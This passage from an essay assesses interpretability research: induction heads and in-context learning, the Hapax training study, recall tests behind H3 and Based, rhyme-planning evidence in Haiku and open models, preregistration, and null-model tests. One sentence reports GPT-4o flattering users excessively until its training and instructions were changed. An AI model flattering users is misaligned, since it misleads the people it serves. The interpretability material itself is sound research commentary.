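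The simple story makes three claims about an induction head: it copies only the token it attends to, it searches only the records left by the previous-token head, and it searches only for the current token. Tested separately, these recovered 90%, 79% and 51%. Tested together, they recovered 35%, which is close to the product of the three figures. The researchers then added detail step by step:

| Explanation | Share recovered |
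| --- | --- |
| The simple two-head story | 35% |
| Adding the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Letting the heads use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Allowing for first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 86% |
| Allowing for exceptions in the previous-token head | 89% |

Some of these details make obvious sense. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier text, and two matches are better evidence of a repeat than one. Others are fiddly, such as the previous-token head often skipping the apostrophe in "I've" and attending from "ve" to "I".

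Another version scored 91% by leaving several heads unrestricted. An explanation that ruled nothing out would score 100%, so a score means little unless we know how much the explanation claims. The researchers also chose their refinements by looking at one model's scores, so the finer details may not carry over to other models.

I think a score of 35% is bad for the diagram but not so bad for the finding. The heads do match and copy, and what the diagram leaves out is mostly extra information that helps them decide where to attend. Some of the researchers behind the original claim guessed the score roughly right in advance, so they hadn't mistaken the diagram for the whole mechanism, though someone who had seen only the diagram could easily have done so.

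The narrow finding has also held up in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in models that had to learn made-up token sequences from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did far worse. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

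### Which heads learn from examples

Most people use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy because the word isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues discussed both meanings and chose the broader one, but later researchers often treated induction heads as the main mechanism behind learning from examples too.

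Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for a task such as naming capitals. They then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, where the examples no longer showed the task. A head scored highly if inserting its average made the right answer more likely.

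In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, ablating function vector heads harmed learning from examples much more than ablating induction heads did. Ablating induction heads still did some harm, but the two groups are hard to separate. Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both scores, yet function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads again, this time leaving the top function vector heads intact. In models with over a billion parameters, this was about as harmful as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still did serious damage.

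By the measure that Olsson and colleagues had chosen, the result was reversed. Induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. So the 2022 measurements were sound, but they were of something other than learning from examples. The argument by analogy would also have given the wrong answer about large models, because the two kinds of head were about equally important for learning from examples in the smallest model but not in the large ones.

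Induction heads might still play a bigger role in how models develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change. They speculate that copying is a stepping stone to the more abstract skill, which can't be tested by ablating a finished model.

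### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested it by discouraging copying from the start of training. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to predict every token, but they left out predictions of any token that completes a pair already seen in the same passage, such as "ley" after the second "urs". These were 31.7% of the tokens. They call the method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

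They trained two models with a billion parameters each, one normally and one with Hapax. The Hapax model was 66% less accurate at continuing repeated random sequences. This wasn't simply because it learned from fewer tokens. At step 5,000, the Hapax model scored 13.3%, while a model that skipped the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5% and the normal model scored 93.7%. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads matched repeats strongly, compared with one in the Hapax model.

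Learning from examples survived. The researchers used 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer and not merely find it in the prompt. Since some tasks have few possible answers, the right one can turn up among the examples anyway, so they also ran a version that prevented this:

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Normal model | Hapax model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer may appear among the examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
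| Answer never appears among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The normal model evidently got some answers by copying. The sudden jump that Olsson and colleagues measured also disappeared under Hapax, which suggests that the jump reflects little more than the model learning to copy.

This is good evidence that models don't need the sudden appearance of strong induction heads to learn from examples. It doesn't rule out that they need some copying, since the Hapax model could still do a little. The main comparison also uses only one training run of each kind, though two more seeds and a larger pair of models gave similar results. Accuracy was low on many of the tasks. On translating single words, the normal model scored about 4% and the Hapax model about 6%.

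The larger claim is therefore much narrower now. Induction heads explain much of what a model gains from repetition, but not most of what people now mean by in-context learning. Repetition is still a substantial part of language if nearly a third of tokens complete a repeated pair. Other heads may also do some of the looser matching. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues distinguish heads that copy tokens from heads that copy the meanings of whole words.

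### Random seeds and a mathematical theory

Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so the induction heads could have depended on lucky starting weights. Trott studied previous-token heads, which form the first half of the circuit, in Pythia models trained from different random starts. The growth curves of these heads had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier and attended more strongly to the previous token. They appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training, while Olsson and colleagues saw the jump in their models between 2.5 and 5 billion. This order would be expected if induction heads depend on previous-token heads, although the two studies used different models and data.

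Trott considers induction heads good candidates for a general finding. They occur in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and always work with an earlier head. Their function is also defined in terms of tokens, which the model actually processes, whereas a label such as "related to social situations" depends on a human category that the model may not use.

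This precision makes induction heads convenient to study mathematically. Researchers can define a small task that requires one, simplify the network and work out how training produces it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head. They also found that the time it takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length takes about four times as long.

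This square law is a quantitative result, which stamp collecting is not supposed to produce. It applies to a simplified transformer on an artificial task, and may not hold in a commercial model. Other researchers have tried to explain why the heads form so abruptly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) adapts an idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists switch brain cells on and off with light, to isolate the parts of the circuit that drive the sudden change.

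A theory of how induction heads form should also let people control that process. Şahin and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wang and Murfet, who gave some tokens more weight than others while training a model with three million parameters. Depending on which tokens they chose, they could make induction heads form sooner, later or not at all. This tests an account of training the way setting weights by hand tested the account of curve detectors, though again in a very small model.

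### New architectures and Potts's reply to sceptics

Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who was unimpressed by Cammarata's essay on clean neurons, otherwise defends the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers the complaint that interpretability never improves AI systems. One of his examples is that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, such as H3 and Based. A state space model compresses all the text it has processed into a fixed-size memory, so it needs less compute than a transformer on long texts.

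*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) supports his view. It tested several models on a task called "Induction Head", which required them to recall the token that had followed a special marker. A transformer's attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8% (guessing gives 5%). Fu and colleagues concluded that these state space models couldn't remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They designed H3 to do both, and it scored 100%. On ordinary web text, H3's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and at least 24.0 for the older state space models.

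Fu and colleagues justified the test by citing Olsson and colleagues for the view that such tasks account for most in-context learning. Less than a year earlier, Olsson and colleagues had said only that this might be true. H3 still improved on its predecessors, presumably because the narrow ability is useful whether or not it explains most in-context learning. Its success is therefore not evidence for the larger claim.

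The test also turned out to be too easy to pass. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found that H3 and similar designs still predicted real text less well than transformers. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier pair, although these were only 6.4% of all tokens. The older tests required one recall per text, from a tiny vocabulary, while real text requires many, so they wrote a harder test with several recalls.

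That test guided the design of Based, introduced in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024). Based combines an approximation of attention over the whole text, which takes little compute, with exact attention over a short stretch of recent tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat Mamba, a leading state space model, by an average of 6.22 points on tasks that need a lot of recall. It remained well behind a transformer, scoring 24% on one of these tasks to the transformer's 73%.

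Potts seems right to credit induction heads for H3, but they influenced Based less than Potts implies. Machine learning researchers had studied this kind of recall since 1969, and the work on induction heads was one of several reasons they returned to it. Based is also built from two forms of attention, so the term "state space model" fits it only loosely.

His other replies vary in strength. He answers those who think networks are too complex to understand by saying that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, and so ought to be easier to understand than living things. The microprocessor in Jonas and Kording's study was also closed, deterministic and built by people, but the standard methods still failed on it. He also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, which makes it almost trivially true that interpretability has contributed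 to progress.

He concedes the objection about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem.

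## Planning ahead in rhyming verse: from one model to many

Anyone can look for induction heads, because many of the models that contain them are free to download. In March 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reported a more surprising mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose weights the company keeps private. The paper found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often has candidate rhyme words ready before it starts the second line. The finding became well known partly because language models produce one token at a time, so it is natural to assume that they improvise.

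### How an attribution graph works

The evidence came from attribution graphs, which show, for one prompt, which features influenced which others and the output. To make one, the researchers first train a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, but it learns to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs from their inputs, so it can replace them. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

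The replacement model is only a rough copy. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, reports that the best replacement for a small research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers therefore add corrections for each prompt they study to make the two models agree exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also hold the model's attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens.

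With attention fixed, the strength of an arrow is the activation of the feature it comes from multiplied by a connection weight, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. For example, a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature would contribute 2. A "capital" feature with activation 3 and a weight of 1 to the same feature would contribute 3, for a total of 5. A program then removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so a researcher groups similar features by hand and draws a much simpler diagram.

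For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the diagram runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The diagram describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku completed the prompt with "Sacramento".

### The rabbit and the habit

The main example of planning begins with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, "rabbit" traces back to features that were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, so the result counts a little against the charge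 of storytelling.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku end the line with "habit" instead. The researchers also suppressed both words and injected "green", using a feature they had found in another poem. This made "green" a likely ending when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens.

Another graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line, suggested that the planned word also shapes the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which suit a line ending in "a starving rabbit". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, Haiku ended the line with "habit" and wrote different words leading up to it.

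The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once per poem, it succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 83%. The count may be slightly too high, because one line shown as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". Injecting "green" after a line ending in "light" spoils the rhyme, so the experiment shows how strongly these features can control a line but is only weak evidence of how often Haiku relies on them. Without any injection, the researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether Haiku had no plan in the other half or the transcoder had no feature for it.

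### What the researchers said about selection

Lindsey and colleagues were unusually open about how they chose their examples. They reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried" and described the published examples as success cases, "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They added that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that they had not preregistered their hypotheses or made a blinded comparison.

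With these statements, the researchers largely answer the charge that they hid the selection, but "a quarter" is hard to use as a measurement. They don't report how many prompts they tried or how they picked them, and they judged for themselves what was satisfying. They present the examples as existence proofs, a claim that selected cases can support.

They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of an intervention, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. They warn that their method guarantees some of the effects on other features, and therefore give most weight to changes in what Haiku writes.

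A later project's funding application on Manifund, a site where researchers seek grants, said that Anthropic had provided only "a single piece of evidence for this for a single prompt". That is wrong, because the carrot couplet alone went through several kinds of intervention and the injection experiment covered 25 other poems. The criticism is more accurate about the claim that Haiku writes towards its planned word, since most of the detailed evidence for that comes from one couplet.

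### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

The project became *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the earlier evidence more fairly, as a few persuasive examples from a closed model that outsiders cannot check. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, without using a transcoder. Computing for the project cost only $600 to $800, according to its report on Manifund.

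They used 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten rhyme sounds. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they averaged its activations at the end of lines with each sound and subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations of one token at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

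Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model, and in most of them it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. This is weaker evidence of planning than it sounds, because the last word sets the sound to be matched, and changing its activations may only change which sound that is. A model that attended back to that word when it needed a rhyme, without planning ahead, would respond in the same way.

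Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the rest of the second line leads up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete the remaining words. If "Soaring above bathed in a golden" tends to produce "light" without the first line, the wording must favour that ending. In all the models, the original rhyme sound came back more often than chance. Lines written under steering favoured the new sound to a similar degree, even though their first lines had been written for the old one. Shared subject matter, such as a first line about night leading to a second line about light, could explain the result for unsteered lines but can't easily explain the result for steered ones.

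The models differed from Haiku in two ways. Steering on the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The models also seemed to prepare a sound more than a particular word. When the researchers tried to make the line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, the probability of a word changed by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suspect that planning for specific words emerges in larger models. Their conclusion that planning is universal therefore applies to a looser kind of planning than Lindsey and colleagues described.

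### Two conditions for planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, with two conditions that a model can fail separately. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one.

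Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would satisfy the forward condition. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

A better test is a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tried five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for the coming word, such as "accountant", were active before the article. Ablating them made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases they had got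 wrong. Multiplying random features didn't help. This is good evidence of planning one word ahead.

Couplets gave a different result. On 985 first lines, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers steered the model by changing its features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which met the forward condition. To test the backward condition, they took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model finish them. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the wording produced under steering had not made the new rhyme more likely.

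The graphs suggest this is because the model writes most of the line with little planning and, when it detects that the end is near, attends back to the first line to retrieve the rhyme sound. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word became active slightly earlier, such as one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". This looks like planning for a phrase, but much less planning than Haiku seemed to do.

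Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, as did Maar and colleagues, but the two groups disagree about backward planning. Differences between their tests could explain this. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight lean in the wording towards the rhyme could produce a rate above chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which gave the model another source for the rhyme, and then required the steered wording to do better than the original. Their steering also failed more often than it worked, which would have diluted any difference. The two results are compatible if these models write towards a rhyme only weakly.

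Neither team was fully independent of the original work. Emmanuel Ameisen was one of its main contributors, and Callum McDougall is an author of both the 2025 paper and *What's the Plan?*. Anthropic also credits Michael Hanna with co-developing the open-source software that makes attribution graphs, with Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. But this overlap makes the negative result on couplets more convincing, because Ameisen had little reason to want it.

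### Information that most models don't use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shares no authors with the 2025 paper. It distinguishes two findings that are easy to confuse, that the line break contains information about the rhyme and that the model uses this information. It covers models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

The study used simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme word from a model's activations. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first token of the new line. In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy grew with model size, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies, so the result reflects something about verse.

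Activation patching produced very different results. When Ma and Rui patched the line break with activations from a line with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, the effect was close to zero, although patching the last word of the first line worked well. The 63% comes from only five pairs of lines, but even the low end of its 95% interval (48% to 78%) is far from zero.

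In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depends on activations at the last word in the early layers and at the line break from around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads. Patching the path through all five produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, which was about 90% of the effect of overwriting everything at the line break. Patching the three that attended most strongly to the last word did almost nothing, so a researcher who tested heads only one at a time would have missed them.

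From the probes alone, Ma and Rui could have reported signs of planning in three families of models, but their patching shows that most of these models carry the information to the line break without relying on it there. Maar and colleagues had already singled out Gemma 3 27B by steering, so two teams using different interventions agree about that model.

### Why the verdicts differ

A model could produce a good rhyme in at least four ways, and the tests respond to them differently:

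| How the model rhymes | Probe finds the rhyme at the line break | Patching the line break changes the rhyme | Earlier words lead up to the rhyme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks back at the first line only when it needs the last word | Not necessarily | No | No |
| Also copies the sound to the line break, but never uses the copy | Yes | No | No |
| Looks back at the first line throughout the second | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
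| Stores the rhyme at the line break and writes towards it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a successful probe counts as planning, then a model plans even when it never uses the copy of the rhyme that the probe finds. Ma and Rui require the model to use what a position holds, and only Gemma-3-27B did so at the line break. Maar and colleagues also accept a model that keeps looking back at the first line, provided that the rhyme affects the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen would accept such a model too, but their test requires a larger effect on those words. So "language models plan their rhymes" can be true of all 23 models in one study and of only one model in another, without either team being wrong.

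None of the open-model studies tests the original claim that Haiku stores particular words at the line break, and Haiku may be unusual. Planning generally increased with model size in these studies, but size can't be the whole explanation, because steering on the line break worked in Gemma 2 9B while patching it failed in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The replications support the narrow finding that a language model can store a rhyme at the line break and write towards it. They also show that assuming most models do this because Haiku does would have been a mistake.

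### A thousand graphs, ten reviewed, two interesting

Reading a graph by hand takes one to two hours, so it is hard to study a large sample. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the grouping and labelling of features, which they say had always depended on ad hoc human judgement. On questions like the Dallas one, they scored labels by how well a language model could use them to predict what each group of features does. Automatic labels scored 0.81 for predicting effects on the output, compared with 0.65 for human labels, and both did about equally well for predicting which parts of the prompt mattered. The labels therefore don't depend entirely on one researcher's imagination, although the language model that wrote them may have read about the Dallas example.

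Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler system to look for new mechanisms. They made graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, using the small model Gemma-2-2B. One language model labelled the graphs, at a cost of around five cents each, and another rated how interesting they were. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs to review themselves, and found two interesting.

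One graph came from a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the passage had not mentioned water, and with more sampling the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead. It may instead have used the association between roads and rivers to predict "Fork", the next word. Ablating the river features and measuring the probabilities of "Fork" and "River" would show whether the features affect either word, but even an effect on both would not show that the model was planning beyond the next word. In the other graph, the model had to name an Academy Award category, and features for several categories were active at once.

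The researchers found two interesting attribution graphs among the ten that passed a filter, and they never reviewed the other 990. By their own standard, at least 0.2% of the 1,000 graphs are therefore interesting, but the true share could be higher. Two in ten is not a good estimate of the typical yield either, because the filter had already selected those graphs. To find out what the filter missed, the researchers could review a random 100 of the rejected graphs. If none of those were interesting, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the rejects were, which would still allow for nearly 30 more interesting graphs.

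The result also doesn't contradict the figure of a quarter that Lindsey and colleagues reported. They studied a stronger model with a different kind of transcoder, and presumably chose many of their prompts because they expected something interesting to happen. A graph can also be easy to read without being interesting. When Patel and colleagues gave their system 100 questions like the Dallas one, it found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. The success rate depends heavily on the prompts and on what counts as a success, so it means little unless the researchers report both.

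## Preregistration, null models and reporting rules

Preregistration means fixing hypotheses, measures and criteria for success in writing before seeing the results. Patel and colleagues, for example, could have written down what would count as an interesting graph before they opened any. Preregistration mainly addresses the complaint that researchers fit a story to their results afterwards. It also limits cherry-picking, because someone who has announced one analysis can't quietly report the best of twenty analyses.

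Medical researchers have preregistered studies for decades, and psychologists took up the practice after their field's replication crisis. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. Less selective reporting would explain this, although researchers who choose to preregister may also be more cautious to begin with.

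Two interpretability studies from 2026, each by one independent researcher, show how the practice works on neural networks.

### Four pass marks for a small transformer

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters on strings of brackets. At each position, the network had to name the bracket, count how many brackets were still open, and decide whether the string had broken the rules so far. McCann set four pass marks for an explanation of this network:

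| What the explanation must match | Pass mark | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network's outputs | Average divergence below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| The weights | Largest mean squared error below 0.001 | 0 |
| The effect of patching each component | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| The loss after ablating each component | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

McCann points out that the three passes mean very little. The explanation was the trained network itself with its parts labelled, so its weights matched by definition. The two correlations passed because the predicted effects were mathematically equal to the measured ones, apart from small numerical errors. McCann had planned to predict the effect of each component with a quick approximation, but over five training runs its predictions had correlations of between −0.63 and 0.59 with the measured effects. The replacement method adds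 up the network's sensitivity along the whole path from a component's average activation to its real one, and that sum equals the effect of the ablation it is supposed to predict.

The outputs are therefore the only serious test, and the network missed the threshold for them by a factor of 1.74. McCann reported the miss without relaxing the threshold. The threshold could at least detect a bad explanation, because a decoy that confused neighbouring bracket depths had a divergence 977 times as large as the real network's. Trying a decoy on each threshold before adopting it would be a sensible rule for any preregistration, since it shows which thresholds a wrong explanation can fail.

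### A prediction that came out backwards

In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) tested a claim about sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy is how much reference directions have turned after being carried around a closed loop. They return unchanged on a flat sheet but rotated on a globe. Richards predicted more rotation in planes built from two features that were active on a text than in planes that paired an active feature with an inactive one.

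The plan fixed the sample at 390 passages and treated a difference of 25% as large enough to matter. The prediction would count as corroborated only if the whole 95% interval lay above a 25% increase in rotation, and as falsified if the whole interval lay below it. The planes with two active features showed about 26% less rotation, with an interval from 14% to 36% less.

Without the plan, someone could easily have presented this result as what the theory implied all along. Richards suggests a reason for it, that a model may use directions it activates strongly together along smoother parts of its geometry. Because the plan had predicted the opposite, this remains a new hypothesis to test.

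The plan could not establish what the rotation means. The design had not controlled for the overall distortion of the carried directions, which Richards later found accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference. Stretching and shearing alone accounted for only about 14%, and the more cautious of two intervals for that link included zero. The active pairs were also the strongest available, whereas the inactive partners were random, so strength might explain the result better than meaning does.

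Richards couldn't run one planned check as specified because it required estimating how 2,304 dimensions vary together from only 390 points. The plan had named a weaker substitute, which Richards used instead. A reviewer could have noticed the problem before any measurement, which is a good argument for registered reports, a format in which some journals review plans at that stage.

### How far a self-kept record binds

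Richards keeps the plan, the data and the analysis in a public repository with its full history, including one revision made before the experiment to correct a planning estimate taken from the wrong place in the network. This is far more than most case studies offer, but Richards states only that the rules came before anyone "inspected" the measurements, which leaves open whether the measurements already existed. The copy at Zenodo, an outside archive, holds the plan and the results together, so its date can't show which came first, and readers have to rely on the repository history, which Richards maintains. McCann took the pass marks from an earlier position piece and names no outside registry.

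An outside registry would record when the plan was filed, but it could not show that nobody had already run the experiment. A drug trial produces no data until patients enrol, while anyone can download Gemma and run twenty versions of an analysis in an afternoon. Vaccaro addresses the same problem in psychology experiments on AI agents, where John Horton and colleagues had argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds.

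Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because researchers can easily try many versions and report only one that gives a good result. To illustrate, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Depending on which version they reported, researchers could have claimed that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse.

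Critics also object that researchers can explore first and register only what worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Researchers can still lie, but their answer will be on record. Publishing the code doesn't replace this disclosure, because the code doesn't show which analyses were abandoned. A stronger safeguard for interpretability would be to register predictions about an unreleased model, or about prompts that another team will write later.

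A simpler answer to the objection that fixed plans discourage discovery is to allow exploration and label it. McCann's main finding came after the pass marks had failed on new training runs. An autoencoder trained on one run reconstructed another run's activations worse than a constant guess, but after a single rotation of those activations, it worked nearly as well as on its own network. McCann then found the same pattern in nine training runs of Pythia-70m, where reconstructions of the rotated activations explained 85–99% of the variance, depending on the layer. The paper reports the four original pass marks only for the bracket networks, so this result is credible because it was repeated, not because of the preregistration.

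### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in the fish's brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. They had made many comparisons and deliberately did not correct for the number of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the dead salmon as a model for testing explanations. A researcher runs the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question. If the analysis still produces an explanation, getting one from a trained network is poor evidence that the network has the mechanism.

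In a demonstration, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained BERT with random weights. They looked for correlations between the main patterns of activation in each layer and whether a sentence was favourable. Several correlations passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A simple classifier trained on the activations also beat chance.

At a threshold of 0.05, one test in twenty passes by chance when there is no real effect, so 600 comparisons would produce about 30 false findings. The Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here would lower it to about 0.00008. The researchers deliberately left the correction out and don't expect the correlations to remain significant with it.

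The classifier is a harder case, because its success need not be luck. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a classifier can learn that "dreadful" tends to appear in bad reviews. Collecting more sentences would only make it more certain that the classifier beats guessing. A fair test has to compare the trained network with random ones, using

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + all random networks)

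If 9 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 10/101, or about 0.10. With 20 random networks, p can be as low as 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test does not have to take much compute.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to 1,000 review sentences and 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Classifiers using each layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than chance, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random copies. A successful classifier is therefore weak evidence of what training added. The result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, and later layers tended to beat the random copies by more.

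Trained networks did better on two other tasks. BERT's middle layers beat the random copies at identifying parts of speech. In Pythia-160m, the final layers clearly beat random versions at encoding the latitude and longitude of places. Those random versions kept the trained embeddings, which already contained a good deal of geographic information, so the comparison measured only what the layers after the embeddings contributed. Heap and colleagues also used more than one kind of random network. Researchers need to report which kind they used because each tests something different.

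A null model mainly tests whether a finding depends on what the network learned. The label can still be wrong.

### Explanations as estimates

The dead salmon paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, which need different remedies:

| Failure | Example | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The estimate is unstable or lucky | A circuit changes when the researcher redraws the prompts | More data, corrections and intervals |
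| No permitted explanation fits well | The researcher considers only single directions, but the network uses something else | Reporting the error that remains |
| Several explanations fit equally well | Rival circuits all reproduce the output | More varied interventions |
| The measurement doesn't match the claim | A classifier reads a concept that the network never uses | Null models and interventions |

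Correcting for multiple comparisons helps only with the first. The paper treats the third as the most fundamental and illustrates it with a tiny network. Units A and B each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If either unit is ablated, the other still reproduces the output perfectly. These two single-unit circuits are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between them. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so that circuit is ruled out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

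More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like an average computed from a sample. Researchers first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They then look for the explanation with the lowest average error, report how much it changes with new data, and list any other explanations that fit about as well. Researchers who had only ablated units in the tiny network could report that either unit is enough, but not that A is the mechanism.

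According to the paper, Shi and colleagues' tests of circuits come closest to the proposal so far. Under the proposal, researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they like, but readers could see that choice and object to it.

### Coverage and held-out prediction as numbers

An explanation can survive all these checks and still concern a tiny part of a network. Coverage puts a figure on this:

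coverage = components whose explanations pass a stated test / all components of that kind

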